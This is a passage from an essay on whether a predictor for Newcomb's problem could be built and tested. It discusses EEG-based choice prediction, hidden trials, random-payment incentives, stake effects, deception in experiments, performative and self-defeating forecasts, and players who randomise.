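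In *Predicting rock–paper–scissors choices based on single‐trial EEG signals*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) tried to predict each of a player's choices separately. They used scalp electrodes, which require no surgery, to record 40 people playing 330 rounds against a computer.

An experimenter could adapt the real-time system to Newcomb's problem by having the player move the left hand to take one box and the right hand to take both. The computer would fill the opaque box half a second before the signal, and the player would have to move as soon as the signal came. If the system were equally accurate for both hands, even 63% accuracy would be far more than an evidential reasoner needs to justify taking one box at the usual stakes. At Naito and Shirado's stakes, 72% would be enough but 63% would not.

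The timing would change the problem, though, because the player would do most of the deliberating during the countdown, before the computer filled the box, and so could still influence the prediction. Even a causal reasoner would have a reason to prepare to raise the left hand and then switch to the right at the last moment if possible. This is Burgess's two-stage problem with only half a second for the second stage. Haynes asked whether people could make the switch, and Maoz and colleagues list such reversals among the things researchers could study with their system.

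It is also unclear whether the system would predict the choice or only the hand movement. To find out, the experimenter could tell players which hand stands for which choice only when the signal is given. Players could still decide between one box and two during the countdown, but they could not prepare to move a particular hand. If accuracy then fell to chance, the system had been detecting preparation for the movement, and it would not help a predictor that had to fill the boxes before that preparation began.

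## Can a trial pass for the real, high-stakes game?

The players in these experiments competed for a few dollars or a few cents, and a trial game pays nothing. A builder who wants to use trials to predict a choice about $1,000,000 has to get players to take a worthless game as seriously as a valuable one. The hidden-trial program does this by making its trials and its real game look the same. Its trials may then predict choices in that real game fairly well, but players have little reason to take the real game more seriously than a trial.

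### Three degrees of disguise

The strength of the disguise depends on what the player knows:

| The player knows | The disguise relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about trials | The player never suspecting one | A simulated copy that believes its choice is the real one |
| That some games are trials, but not which | Trials and the real game looking alike | The hidden-trial program, for someone who reads only its opening message |
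| The stopping rule as well | Random numbers that the player cannot see | The hidden-trial program, for someone who reads the code |

A player who has never heard of trials treats every game as certain to count, as the player in Newcomb's story does. This is the best way to make a trial pass for the real game, but it can fail as soon as the player suspects that trials exist. A player who expects trials treats each game as one that might count, so their existence doesn't have to be kept secret. If the player knows the stopping rule, they can work out how likely the current game is to be real and plan around it in the ways described earlier.

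Some features of a game can give a trial away whatever the player has been told. The posted program deals with some of these better than others:

| Clue | Why it exposes a trial | Does the posted program avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing payout | A player who chooses and receives nothing knows that the game was a trial | Yes, because the player finds out only after choosing and was expecting trials anyway |
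| Feedback | The screen may look different in trials and in the real game | Yes, because the prompt never changes and the same figure follows every trial |
| Repetition | A player who answers the same question many times knows that most answers don't count | No, and the promise of at least five trials exposes the first five |
| Implausible prize | A player who doubts the money treats every game as practice | No, because the program has no money |

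A missing payout would be much more damaging if the player didn't know that trials existed, because the first unpaid game would reveal them. An experimenter could delay the discovery by promising to pay all winnings at the end.

Doubts about the prize matter even when the predictor is perfect. Suppose a player trusts the visible $1,000 but thinks the chance of actually being paid the million is v. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × v and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so the player should take both boxes unless v is above one in a thousand. Someone offered a million dollars by a student running a study might reasonably put v lower than that.

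Nobody playing the posted program expects to be paid in either the trials or the real game, so the two are alike in this respect. But the program is predicting what people type when no money is involved.

### The questionnaire plan

Another LessWrong commenter described trying, in about 2001, to predict Newcomb choices with psychological tests. The commenter, then an undergraduate, wanted a questionnaire that would do better than chance in a controlled Newcomb game. If questions alone were not enough, the next step would be to time people's answers on a computer, in milliseconds.

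Part of the motive was to prove Martin Gardner wrong. Gardner, who wrote about the problem in *Scientific American*, believed that a predictor who was right even 51% of the time would create a logical contradiction and so could not exist. If anyone offered him the boxes, he would suspect a hoax or a badly controlled experiment and take both boxes. The commenter thought someone should build the predictor to find out.

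The plan had four steps:

1. Participants fill in several ready-made psychological tests, such as personality inventories and surveys of religious belief.
2. Among these is a Newcomb questionnaire, which explains the problem, checks that they understand it and asks what they would do.
3. The experimenter scores the tests and predicts each participant's choice.
4. Participants receive the same Newcomb questionnaire again, with a cover sheet saying that their final answer will now determine what they are paid.

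The other tests would keep the Newcomb question from standing out, so people would answer it without special care. They would also make it believable that somebody could predict the participants' choices, and they might show which traits go with one-boxing.

Participants don't know that the first questionnaire is a trial. It needs no payout, because people don't expect questionnaires to pay. But it doesn't resemble the real game, since it asks what people would do, while the second questionnaire asks what they will do for money. The cover sheet also later reveals that the first questionnaire was a trial. A participant who remembers answering "one box" can then guess that the prediction was one-boxing and take both. The other tests offer some protection, because the participant can't tell how much weight the experimenter gave to that answer.

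A reader asked whether it would be simpler to ask people if they would one-box. The plan already included that question, so the other tests would have been worth adding only if they predicted people's choices better than their own answers did.

The commenter foresaw several difficulties. A student could not afford large prizes, and without them people's answers might not reflect what they would really do. Telling participants how accurate the predictor was could change their choices. A first-time player might toss a coin and, if it came up "two boxes", leave with both prizes. The questionnaire needed to identify such people without suggesting the coin toss to them.

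Participants' prior experience was another difficulty. A bright twelve-year-old who has just heard of the problem differs from someone who has publicly announced a choice, or someone playing for the fifth time who has learned how the predictor works. Participants might also influence one another by talking or watching each other play. The commenter considered asking them when they first heard of the problem and how often they had seen the questionnaire, and having the experimenter record an independent estimate.

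The project ended because the commenter could not get the ready-made tests, struggled to find people patient enough to fill in questionnaires, never settled on a final version and collected almost no data. The project therefore provides no evidence about whether such a predictor would work.

### Paying for one game at random

Experimental economists have a cheaper way to attach real money to many choices. A participant makes, say, twenty choices, and the experimenter then draws one at random and pays only for that one. The experimenter can truthfully say that any game might count, because the other nineteen become trials only after the draw.

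Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) proved in *Incentives in Experiments* that paying people for one randomly drawn game gives them a reason to choose truthfully if their preferences meet a condition called statewise monotonicity. Suppose two complete sets of answers differ only in game 7, and a person would prefer the first set's answer if game 7 were the only game. The first set is better if the draw picks game 7 and equally good if it picks any other. Statewise monotonicity means that the person prefers the first set. If this is all the experimenter can assume, this payment method is essentially the only one that works.

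People can have reasons to break this condition. For example, a person who dislikes betting at unknown odds might face an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. One question offers a bet on red, another offers a bet on black, and a coin toss decides which one pays. If the share of red balls is r, taking both bets wins with probability ½r + ½(1 − r), which is ½ whatever r is, so the coin toss removes the uncertainty the person dislikes. *Randomize at your own Risk*, an experiment on such choices, suggests that about half of the people who were averse to unknown odds treated their choices as one combined problem. A player who treated twenty Newcomb games as one combined problem might mix one-boxing and two-boxing, even if they would firmly choose one box in a single game.

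Newcomb's problem faces a more serious obstacle. The theorem assumes the questions are fixed, but a predictor that learns from earlier games changes the questions, which gives the player the extra reason to one-box described earlier. An experimenter can prevent this by sealing all twenty predictions before the first game, basing them on questionnaires or other people's choices. This would keep the games separate, but the predictor could not learn from them.

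### When the money is certain

*Validated RIS* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2025) tested random payment on 1,003 people online. Each person answered 24 questions, then answered one of them again. Participants knew from the start that either one of the first 24 questions, picked at random, or the last question would pay, with equal chances for the two parts. Each of the first 24 questions therefore had a 1-in-48 chance of counting. Participants learned which part would pay just before the last question, so about half knew that their last answer would count and the rest knew that it would not.

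| Choice | 1-in-48 chance of counting | Certain to count | Certain not to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a sure $5 over an 80% chance of $7 | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Made the same safe choice within a two-stage lottery | 74% | 69% | 71% |
| Took a 25% chance of $5 over a 20% chance of $7 | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Picked the picture with more black dots | 61% | 84% | 49% |

Random payment made no significant difference to the first two choices but a large difference to the others. The dots are the clearest case because everybody wants to pick the right picture and earn $5 more. With a 1 in 48 chance of payment, that $5 is worth about ten cents on average. People's preferences hadn't changed, but they tried harder when the answer was certain to count, spending a median of 57 seconds on the pictures, compared with 20 seconds in the first part.

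The effect on the lotteries may be smaller than the table shows. Calford and Chakraborty also recruited 490 people who answered only one question, for pay. Of those offered a choice between a 25% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $7, 64% took the safer lottery. That is ten points above the figure for random payment, compared with a gap of 21 points in the table.

Earlier research is divided. Calford and Chakraborty list six studies in which people chose much the same under random payment as when payment was certain, five in which they didn't, and two with mixed results, mostly with smaller samples. The way questions are presented explains some of the disagreement. Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, found that random payment distorted choices when people saw all the questions in one list, but not when the questions appeared in random order on separate screens. The posted program asks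 for one choice at a time, which should reduce the distortion.

Newcomb's problem takes more thought than counting dots. A player who gives a possible trial only a third of the usual attention may go with a first impression, and may notice the argument for two boxes only when the money is definitely at stake. The hidden-trial program can still predict correctly, because the player gives its real game the same limited attention. But its prediction may not hold for a game in which the player knows a million dollars is at stake.

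A builder could make players look more consistent by reminding them of their earlier choices. In a 1989 experiment by Colin Camerer, 80 people learned which of their choices would count for money and could then change it, but only two did. When he repeated a question within the original set, 68.4% gave the same answer. Asking people whether they want to revise an answer encourages them to keep it. In Newcomb's game, the question would also remind them what the predictor had seen.

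### The price of a million-dollar game

Random payment saves a great deal of money, though not enough to make a million-dollar experiment cheap. Suppose that 100 people play twenty games each, and that they all one-box and find the million:

| The experimenter pays for | Total cost | Chance that a given game pays | Average value of the visible $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every game | $2 billion | Certain | $1,000 |
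| One game per player | $100 million | 1 in 20 | $50 |
| One game of one player | $1 million | 1 in 2,000 | 50 cents |

With a more ordinary budget of $10 a player, each person would have a 1-in-100,000 chance of being paid. Any particular game would have a 1-in-2,000,000 chance of paying out, so the visible $1,000 would be worth a twentieth of a cent on average.

None of this should affect the choices of players who care only about average winnings, because the draw lowers the average value of both prizes by the same factor. The million is still worth a thousand times the visible sum. But the dot-counting result shows that people put less effort into a choice that is unlikely to count.

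The experimenter could instead guarantee payment and shrink the prizes. Keeping the usual ratio with $10 in the opaque box leaves one cent in the visible one, and many people would leave a cent behind without considering the prediction. Naito and Shirado avoided this by putting $1 beside a possible $3, but an evidential reasoner then needs a much more accurate predictor to justify one-boxing than under the usual ratio. An affordable experiment therefore has to give up guaranteed payment, large prizes or the usual ratio between them.

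### Do choices at small stakes carry over to large ones?

Some television game shows serve as experiments that researchers could not afford to run. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied the British show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Whatever the other player does, stealing never leaves a player with less money than splitting, so its appeal is roughly the same as that of taking both boxes.

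The researchers examined 574 choices in 287 episodes, with jackpots from £2.85 to £100,150. Running the show as an experiment would have cost £2.8 million in winnings. Overall, 52.8% of finalists chose to split the jackpot. The rate was 73.4% for jackpots up to £500 and about 45% for larger ones, and stayed roughly flat above £1,500.

Chance largely determined the size of the jackpot, so the finalists who played for small sums were probably much like those who played for large ones. If so, a predictor that recorded 100 people's choices in games for up to £500, and predicted the same choices for a large jackpot, would be wrong about at least 28 of them. The error would be much smaller if the trial games were played for £2,000.

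The flat part of the curve is encouraging for anyone who can't afford to offer a million pounds. But it doesn't show that every kind of choice levels off above £1,500, because what counts as a small sum depends on the setting. Several hundred pounds is a lot in a laboratory, but van den Assem and colleagues think finalists saw it as trivial compared with the jackpots they might have had, and chose to split to look good on television.

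They describe similar evidence from *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants choose between a sure sum and an uncertain prize. Thierry Post and colleagues ran two classroom versions in 2008, with average prizes of €40 and €400. Within each version, people took fewer risks as the stakes rose. Yet the two groups made similar choices, and both resembled the contestants on television, where the average prize was €400,000. People seem to have judged each sum against the others in the same game.

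Most other experiments have also found that higher stakes make little difference, even when they reach several months' wages. The main exception is that people become more willing to accept a poor offer when a lot of money is at stake. So small prizes can be a reasonable guide to large ones. Relying on them is riskier when the trial and the real game are in the same session, because players can compare the two. A $10 trial prize would seem trivial next to a real prize of $1,000,000.

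Higher stakes might have a different effect in Newcomb's problem than on these shows, none of which had a predictor. A finalist who splits is also being generous to someone, whereas a one-boxer is usually trying to get the million.

### Should the experimenter lie?

An experimenter could avoid weak incentives by telling each player that every game is real and certain to pay, then inventing an excuse to play again. Players would presumably give these trials their full attention. Psychologists sometimes deceive participants, but experimental economists have a firm norm against doing so.

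*What is considered deception in experimental economics* gives two reasons for the norm against deception. Deceiving people may be unethical, and participants who have been deceived may not believe the researcher next time, which makes their choices unreliable. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* describes participants' trust as a public good, because a researcher who lies gets the benefit while the loss of trust also harms other researchers.

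Researchers disagree about whether leaving out the fact that some games are trials counts as deception. Announcing the trials is much safer. The World Bank's blog post on research ethics, *(Mis)Leading from Behind (the Scene)*, makes the same distinction for placebo trials, in which patients know the chance of receiving the treatment but not whether they have received it. The hidden-trial program is similarly honest about having trials, but the posted version gives some players fewer than the promised minimum of five and displays an "accuracy" figure that doesn't measure accuracy.

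The evidence that deception spoils later experiments is mixed. In 2002, Andreas Ortmann and Ralph Hertwig reviewed a wide range of psychology studies and concluded that deception makes people suspicious and that suspicion probably changes their behaviour. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a study that found no such effect. The confidence intervals for the difference between suspicious and unsuspicious participants all included zero, and in a further analysis, no effect was more than 30 times as likely as an effect. The Psychonomic Society still thought it might be too early to drop bans on deception.

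Suspicion could matter in this experiment, even if it makes no difference in most others. A player who suspects that the box is full for everybody, or empty for everybody, should take both boxes, as Gardner said he would. Suspicion matters most at the kind of stakes that experimenters can afford. An evidential reasoner might trust a genuine predictor to be right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. With the usual prizes, this player should one-box unless more than 99.8% sure that the prediction is fake. With Naito and Shirado's prizes, being 59% sure is enough to make taking both boxes the better choice.

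Someone who had read that the AI group's box was always full in Naito and Shirado's first study could safely take both boxes in a repeat of it.

Secret trials have the same weakness. They work because players don't think of them, and once players have heard of one such experiment, they may wonder whether any supposedly real game is a trial, even one run by an honest experimenter. Announced trials survive publicity better, because the player already knows about them and random numbers still conceal which game is real.

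Players' behaviour can also change without their learning any secret. In the early episodes of *Golden Balls*, finalists seemed to judge the jackpot against the largest one possible in that episode, which the host always emphasised. Doubling that maximum raised the chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points. The effect disappeared in the second half of the show's run, when contestants had been able to watch many episodes and see how large the jackpots usually were. A predictor tuned on the first people to play Newcomb's game could go out of date in the same way.

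## Can a prediction stay accurate when the person reacts to it?

The finalists on *Golden Balls* changed their behaviour after watching other people play. Players can also change theirs in response to a prediction, such as "you will take one box", or to what they know about the predictor, such as its rule or its record.

In Newcomb's problem, the player can't see the prediction but is told that it exists and how accurate the predictor has been. In the hidden-trial game, players are also told the program's rule. Sealing the prediction keeps players from reading it and doing the opposite, but they can still react to the predictor's record, so an accuracy figure can become false as soon as players hear it.

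### Forecasts that people can read

People's reaction to a prediction can help make it true (self-fulfilling) or false (self-defeating). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default, charges a high interest rate because of the risk, and so makes default more likely. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The agent never announces a forecast, but the driver can tell what the agent expects and may take more care as a result. A prediction therefore defeats itself, even if unannounced, when someone works out what it is and has both a reason and the ability to act differently.

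The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions to forecasts made accurate economic forecasting generally impossible, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). But Grunberg and Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that if behaviour responds continuously to a published forecast and stays within fixed limits, at least one forecast will come true after people have read it. Herbert Simon used the same mathematics that year to show that a published election poll can be correct even if voters react to it.

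The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Let P be the published share of players who will one-box, and let R(P) be the share who do so after reading it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which makes P a fixed point of R. At P = 0, R(P) cannot be lower than P, and at P = 1 it cannot be higher. If R has no jumps, R(P) − P must therefore equal zero for some P from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose players like to be in the minority, so that R(P) = 0.9 − 0.5P. If a forecaster publishes 90%, only 45% of them will one-box, but if the forecaster publishes 60%, exactly 60% will.

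A real group's response is not quite continuous, because among 100 players the share moves in steps of one percentage point. If the players change their minds at different forecasts, some forecast will still be within a point of the truth. Finding that forecast is harder. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that in a market economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

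Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, from people who do the same, as in a bank run. If everyone does what they expect others to do and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when the forecaster could not have made a correct private one, because the announcement determines what people do.

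### One player who does the opposite

The fixed-point result fails for a single player who always does the opposite of a yes-or-no prediction. If the predictor publishes "one box", the player takes both, and if it publishes "two boxes", the player takes one. There is no intermediate prediction available, so none can match the player's response.

Publishing a probability doesn't help if the player's behavior still changes abruptly when the forecast crosses some threshold. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is certain to happen if the forecast is below 50% and certain not to happen otherwise. A forecaster who corrects each forecast to match the last outcome will alternate between 100% and 0% and be wrong every time. The best available forecast is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast for a fair coin toss.

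Scriven thought his contrarian could defeat statistical forecasts just as easily. If the predictor expects a certain kind of choice r% of the time, the contrarian makes that choice (100 − r)% of the time. But this plan has a fixed point at 50%, because a contrarian who hears that forecast will make the choice 50% of the time. To defeat that forecast too, the contrarian needs a reaction that jumps at 50%.

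A player who only wants money takes both boxes after reading either prediction, so the prediction "two boxes" is a fixed point. A predictor could publish it to everyone, be right about all the money-seekers, and never pay out a million. Newcomb's predictor could therefore be accurate without sealing its forecasts, but it has to seal them to give anyone a reason to take only one box. The published prediction would fail only for players who would give up more than $1,000 to prove it wrong.

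### Scriven's unpredictable person

Scriven argued that a contrarian can also defeat a sealed prediction. He called someone contrapredictive if they care more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. His argument has four steps:

1. The predictor tries to infer the person's choice from some body of information.
2. The person has the same information and enough time and skill to draw the same conclusions from it.
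3. If the information implies a prediction, the person works out what it is and chooses something else.
4. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

Scriven considered this more serious than the familiar problem of people reacting to a public forecast. Secrecy can protect a true forecast from that problem, but it doesn't help here because no prediction would be true. The predictor can't solve this by reversing its forecast, because the person would work out the reversal too.

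A player can easily use this strategy against the hidden-trial program, because they can work out its majority rule by counting. A contrarian who does so becomes the alternating player described earlier. The program then reaches one of the two outcomes that Scriven's argument allows. It either predicts this player wrongly or, under the stopping rule that the commenter probably intended, never makes a prediction.

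Scriven imagined a mysterious device that predicts perfectly during a trial period, and argued that it must fail afterwards. Once people know that it works, its readings become good evidence about what the contrarian will do, and the contrarian can use them to do the opposite. But the contrarian has to know the current reading as well as the device's record. Someone who knows that a brain scanner is right 90% of the time, but can't see its screen, has no way to do the opposite of what it indicates.

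The epilepsy patients who played matching pennies could not see the system's predictions, and the system did better than chance. In *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, Schlesinger (1977) denied that any evidence could establish a predictor's proficiency. That claim is hard to accept for a predictor that only has to beat chance.

### Who can calculate more?

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in Scriven's argument. A failed prediction shows that someone is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor had enough computing capacity to finish its work, since otherwise a more powerful predictor might have succeeded. The person also needs enough capacity to repeat the predictor's calculation. Scriven assumes that both can have enough at the same time, and Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise.

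In "Scriven on Human Unpredictability" (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson saw no reason to assume that a predictor and a person trying to defy it can both have enough capacity to finish their calculations, because the amount each side needs depends on how much the other has. Suppose that following someone else's calculation always takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. To predict a person who can calculate for 1,000 steps, the predictor may need 1,001, and the person would then need 1,002 to follow the predictor. They can't both finish, however much capacity they have. The prediction can be correct if the predictor finishes and the person doesn't, but a predictor that doesn't finish has to guess.

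Lewis and Richardson thought the premise that the person and the predictor can both do enough calculation looked harmless because it was ambiguous. For any given person, some possible predictor can do enough calculation, and for any given predictor, some possible person can. It doesn't follow that a person and a predictor can both do enough against each other.

Scriven could instead imagine a person with no limit, who postpones the choice until the predictor either finishes or proves unable to. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could be unlimited too. If the Compatibility Premise is false, the person and the predictor would then calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

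Their reply still allows the weaker conclusion that every predictor could meet someone it cannot predict. This matters for a thirty-line program that players can follow in their heads, but much less for a predictor with far more data and computing power than the player.

### Announcing the record

A player who knows nothing about the current prediction can still react to the predictor's record. The commenter who planned the 2001 questionnaire worried about this, and a hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be.

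Suppose a predictor always says "one box". Its builder tries it on people who have heard nothing about its record, and 90% of them one-box, so the builder announces an accuracy of 90% to the next group. Of every 100 people in that group, 20 would one-box whatever they heard and 20 would always take both. Each of the other 60 one-boxes only if the announced accuracy is above some personal threshold. If these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a is the announced accuracy, the share who one-box is

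0.2 + 0.6a.

At a = 0.9, this is 74%. The predictor says "one box" to everybody, so it is right 74% of the time. An honest builder will correct the announcement for the next group, which changes the result again:

| Announced accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 74% |
| 74% | 64.4% |
| 64.4% | 58.6% |
| 58.6% | 55.2% |
| 50% | 50% |

Each correction to the announced accuracy brings it closer to the truth but also makes the predictor less accurate. The announced and actual accuracy settle at 50%, the only figure that is still true after it's announced. The builder measured the original 90% correctly, but on people who hadn't heard it. Accuracy measured before disclosure may not hold afterwards, even if the predictor's forecasts never change.

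This predictor is especially vulnerable because its accuracy is simply the share of people who one-box. The builder could have avoided the problem with a predictor that was equally accurate about both kinds of player:

| Predictor | Accuracy after announcing 90% | Accuracy once the announcements settle |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "one box" | 74% | 50% |
| Right about 95% of one-boxers and 60% of two-boxers | 85.9% | 84.8% |
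| Right about 90% of both | 90% | 90% |

The table assumes that each predictor's accuracy for each choice stays the same when the mix of players changes. This may be too optimistic, because the people who switch after hearing a new figure could be the hardest to predict. But accuracy for each choice is still safer to announce than overall accuracy, which changes with the mix even if the predictor's skill stays the same.

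Announcements can also raise accuracy. Suppose everybody reasons evidentially and takes the announced accuracy to apply equally to one-boxers and two-boxers. At the usual stakes, they all one-box if the figure is above 50.05%. If the builder announces 90%, everybody one-boxes, so a predictor that always predicts one-boxing, using no information about the player, is right every time. If the builder announces 40% for the same predictor, everybody takes both boxes and it is always wrong. The next honest announcement would be 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, and either figure would stay accurate.

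### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of such effects. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The usual goal in machine learning is to find the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. In their framework, the data change with the model, because people react to whichever model is in use.

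A model can therefore be the best in two ways. A stable model has the smallest error of any model on the data that it produces, so retraining it on those data would return the same model. An optimal model has the smallest error when we judge each model on the data that it would produce itself.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In Newcomb's terms, suppose a player who hears a forecast of 50% has a 70% chance of one-boxing, and each further point on the forecast adds a fifth of a point to that chance:

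| Published forecast | Actual chance of one-boxing | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast states the chance correctly, while the optimal forecast overstates it by nearly seven points. The optimal forecast still has the smaller error because it makes the player more predictable. A commenter under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post about rewarding forecasters for accuracy, similarly argues that a forecaster whose predictions affect the outcome can score better either by being more accurate or by making the outcome easier to predict, so a rule that normally rewards honesty can reward exaggeration.

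A builder who keeps retraining will approach the stable model, not the optimal one, and only under certain conditions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss, or penalty for errors, must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, and its slope must change at a rate of at most β. For squared error in forecasting a single number, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1, meaning that a one-point change in the forecast must change behaviour by less than one point.

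In the example of announced accuracy, ε is 0.6. Each new announcement is six tenths as far from 50% as the last, so the figures settle. The contrarian's behaviour jumps at 50%, so no value of ε is large enough to describe it, and retraining alternates forever. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions doesn't hold. It can also succeed without them, as when everybody switches at 50.05%.

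### Honest and useless

A predictor can converge to a stable model that has a high error. In the example of announced accuracy, the stable announcement of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, which is the largest possible in that example. Announcing 100% would make the predictor right 80% of the time and reduce the error to 0.20. The builder has to choose between a true announcement and one that makes the predictor more accurate.

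Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss function curves strongly enough and people's behaviour isn't too sensitive to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (*Outside the Echo Chamber*, 2021) warn that the two models can otherwise be far apart, and develop methods that look for the optimal one directly.

Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that an honest forecast may be worth little. He first proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always learn to publish calibrated forecasts, however people react and even if their behaviour changes abruptly. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. Foster and Vohra's theorem, described earlier, requires the current forecast to stay hidden until the outcome is fixed. Perdomo's forecasts can be public, but the tests they pass must treat nearly identical forecasts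 in nearly the same way.

He then gives an example in which such forecasts are as bad as possible. Suppose the chance of one-boxing is one point above the published forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct. But a forecaster can publish 50% half the time and a tiny fraction more than 50% the other half. The first forecast is a point too low and the second about a point too high, so they are right on average, and a test that can't distinguish the two figures won't detect the errors.

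The squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25, because players one-box about half the time and nobody can tell when. If the forecaster always published 0%, only one player in 100 would one-box, and the error would be 0.01. The forecaster is not very good and does influence players, but someone who looked only at the calibrated forecasts and the outcomes might miss both facts.

The same trick works on the contrarian. If a forecaster publishes 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half, the player will one-box after every 49.9% and two-box after every 50%. The forecasts will be perfectly calibrated when rounded to whole percentages, even though anyone who saw the unrounded numbers could predict every choice.

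### From a population to one player

This theory's distinction between a stable and an optimal predictor applies to a single player, and so does its warning about figures measured before disclosure. Its convergence results mostly don't apply, for three reasons.

The theory usually assumes that behaviour changes smoothly. A population's behaviour can change smoothly even if no individual's does. In the announced-accuracy example, the share of one-boxers rises smoothly because 60 people have different thresholds. A single person with a threshold of 70% takes both boxes at 69% and one box at 71%. Suppose the builder of the predictor that always says "one box" plays repeatedly with this person and announces the latest accuracy each time. If the first announced accuracy is above 70%, all later results are 100%, and if it is below 70%, they are all 0%. The final accuracy therefore depends on the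 first announcement, whereas with the population it settles at 50% from any starting point.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model twice produces the same distribution of data. This is reasonable if each round brings new people from the same population. But a single player remembers earlier rounds and learns from them, which makes repeated retraining a repeated game. Participants in Naito and Shirado's five-round study learned in this way, and the AI's accuracy rose although its predictions never changed.

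The third reason is that performative prediction describes how people react without modeling what they want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of methods for predicting people who respond to incentives, identifies this as the main difference between performative prediction and the other models it covers, which start from people's goals. One such model is strategic classification, in which, for example, a bank publishes a rule for granting loans and applicants then change their details to suit it. Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction. In this case, the optimal model is the one the bank would choose if it correctly foresaw the applicants' reactions.

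Strategic classification suits the hidden-trial program better than a model that assumes smooth reactions. The program publishes its rule and seals its prediction, so a player who wants money responds to the rule. Rachel, the two-boxer from Joyce's example, will one-box if the program predicts she will repeat her latest trial choice, and will alternate if it predicts the choice she made in most trials. Because a small change in the rule can change her whole plan, a builder learns more by working out her best response than by measuring how past players reacted to a slightly different program.

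### Players who toss a coin

A player can also respond to a predictor by choosing at random. Scriven recommends this to a contrarian who can't work out the prediction. A contrarian who can work it out does better by choosing the opposite, which defeats the prediction every time, while a fair coin defeats it only half the time.

In the online post *Cheating Omega*, the player tosses two quantum coins, whose results no predictor can foresee, and takes both boxes only if both show tails. The chance of one-boxing is 75%, so a predictor that predicts the more likely choice has to fill the box. The player wins $1,000,250 on average, which is $250 more than from always one-boxing. Lowering the chance of one-boxing towards 50% can raise that gain to almost $500.

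A commenter under the post reports that Nozick anticipated this in the first endnote of his 1969 paper, which stipulates that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the player to randomise consciously. The player with two coins would then average $250. Under this rule, the predictor has to foresee how the player will decide as well as what the player will do, and it leaves the box empty even for a randomising player who will probably one-box.

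Another commenter suggested leaving the box empty unless the player is certain to one-box. A third objected that nobody would ever get the million, because any player could die before choosing and so nobody is certain to do anything. The proposed fix was to require a probability of one-boxing above 99.95%, which would limit the gain from randomising to 50 cents.

A predictor can deal with randomisers less harshly if it knows their probabilities. One of Aaronson's readers objected that quantum randomness would make even an exact copy of a person choose differently. Aaronson replied that the predictor needs to know only the probability p that the player will one-box, and can then fill the box with probability p. The table compares these rules for the player with two coins:

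| Rule for filling the box | Player's average winnings | How often the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it if one-boxing is likelier | $1,000,250 | 75% |
| Fill it with probability p | $750,250 | 62.5% |
| Leave it empty for anyone who randomises | $250 | 25% |

Predicting the more likely choice is the most accurate rule for a player whose p is already settled. But it also rewards players for setting p just above 50%, and the predictor would be right barely half the time against such players. Filling the box with probability p is less accurate when p is settled, but it gives players who can still choose p a reason to raise it to 1, which makes the predictor right every time. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the builder should judge each rule on the behaviour it produces.

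Under any of these rules, the result of the toss gives no information about whether the million is in the box. A player who one-boxes with a known probability of 75% is as likely to find the million when the coins come up "two boxes" as when they come up "one box". Once the coins have landed, even an evidential reasoner who knows this probability has a reason to ignore them and take both boxes. But a player who would act on that reasoning never had a 75% chance of one-boxing, and a predictor that knew the true probability would have left the box empty.

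## What can a test show when the person tested gains by misleading it?

A player can hide the next choice from the predictor by tossing a coin. A player can also give the predictor a misleading record of choices to learn from. Economists know this second behaviour from factories and markets, where people's past choices often determine the terms they get later.

### The ratchet effect

Central planners usually set a factory's next target partly from its present output. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this practice an almost universal feature of economic planning. A manager who beats this year's target earns more now but gets a harder target next year, so the manager may hold production back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

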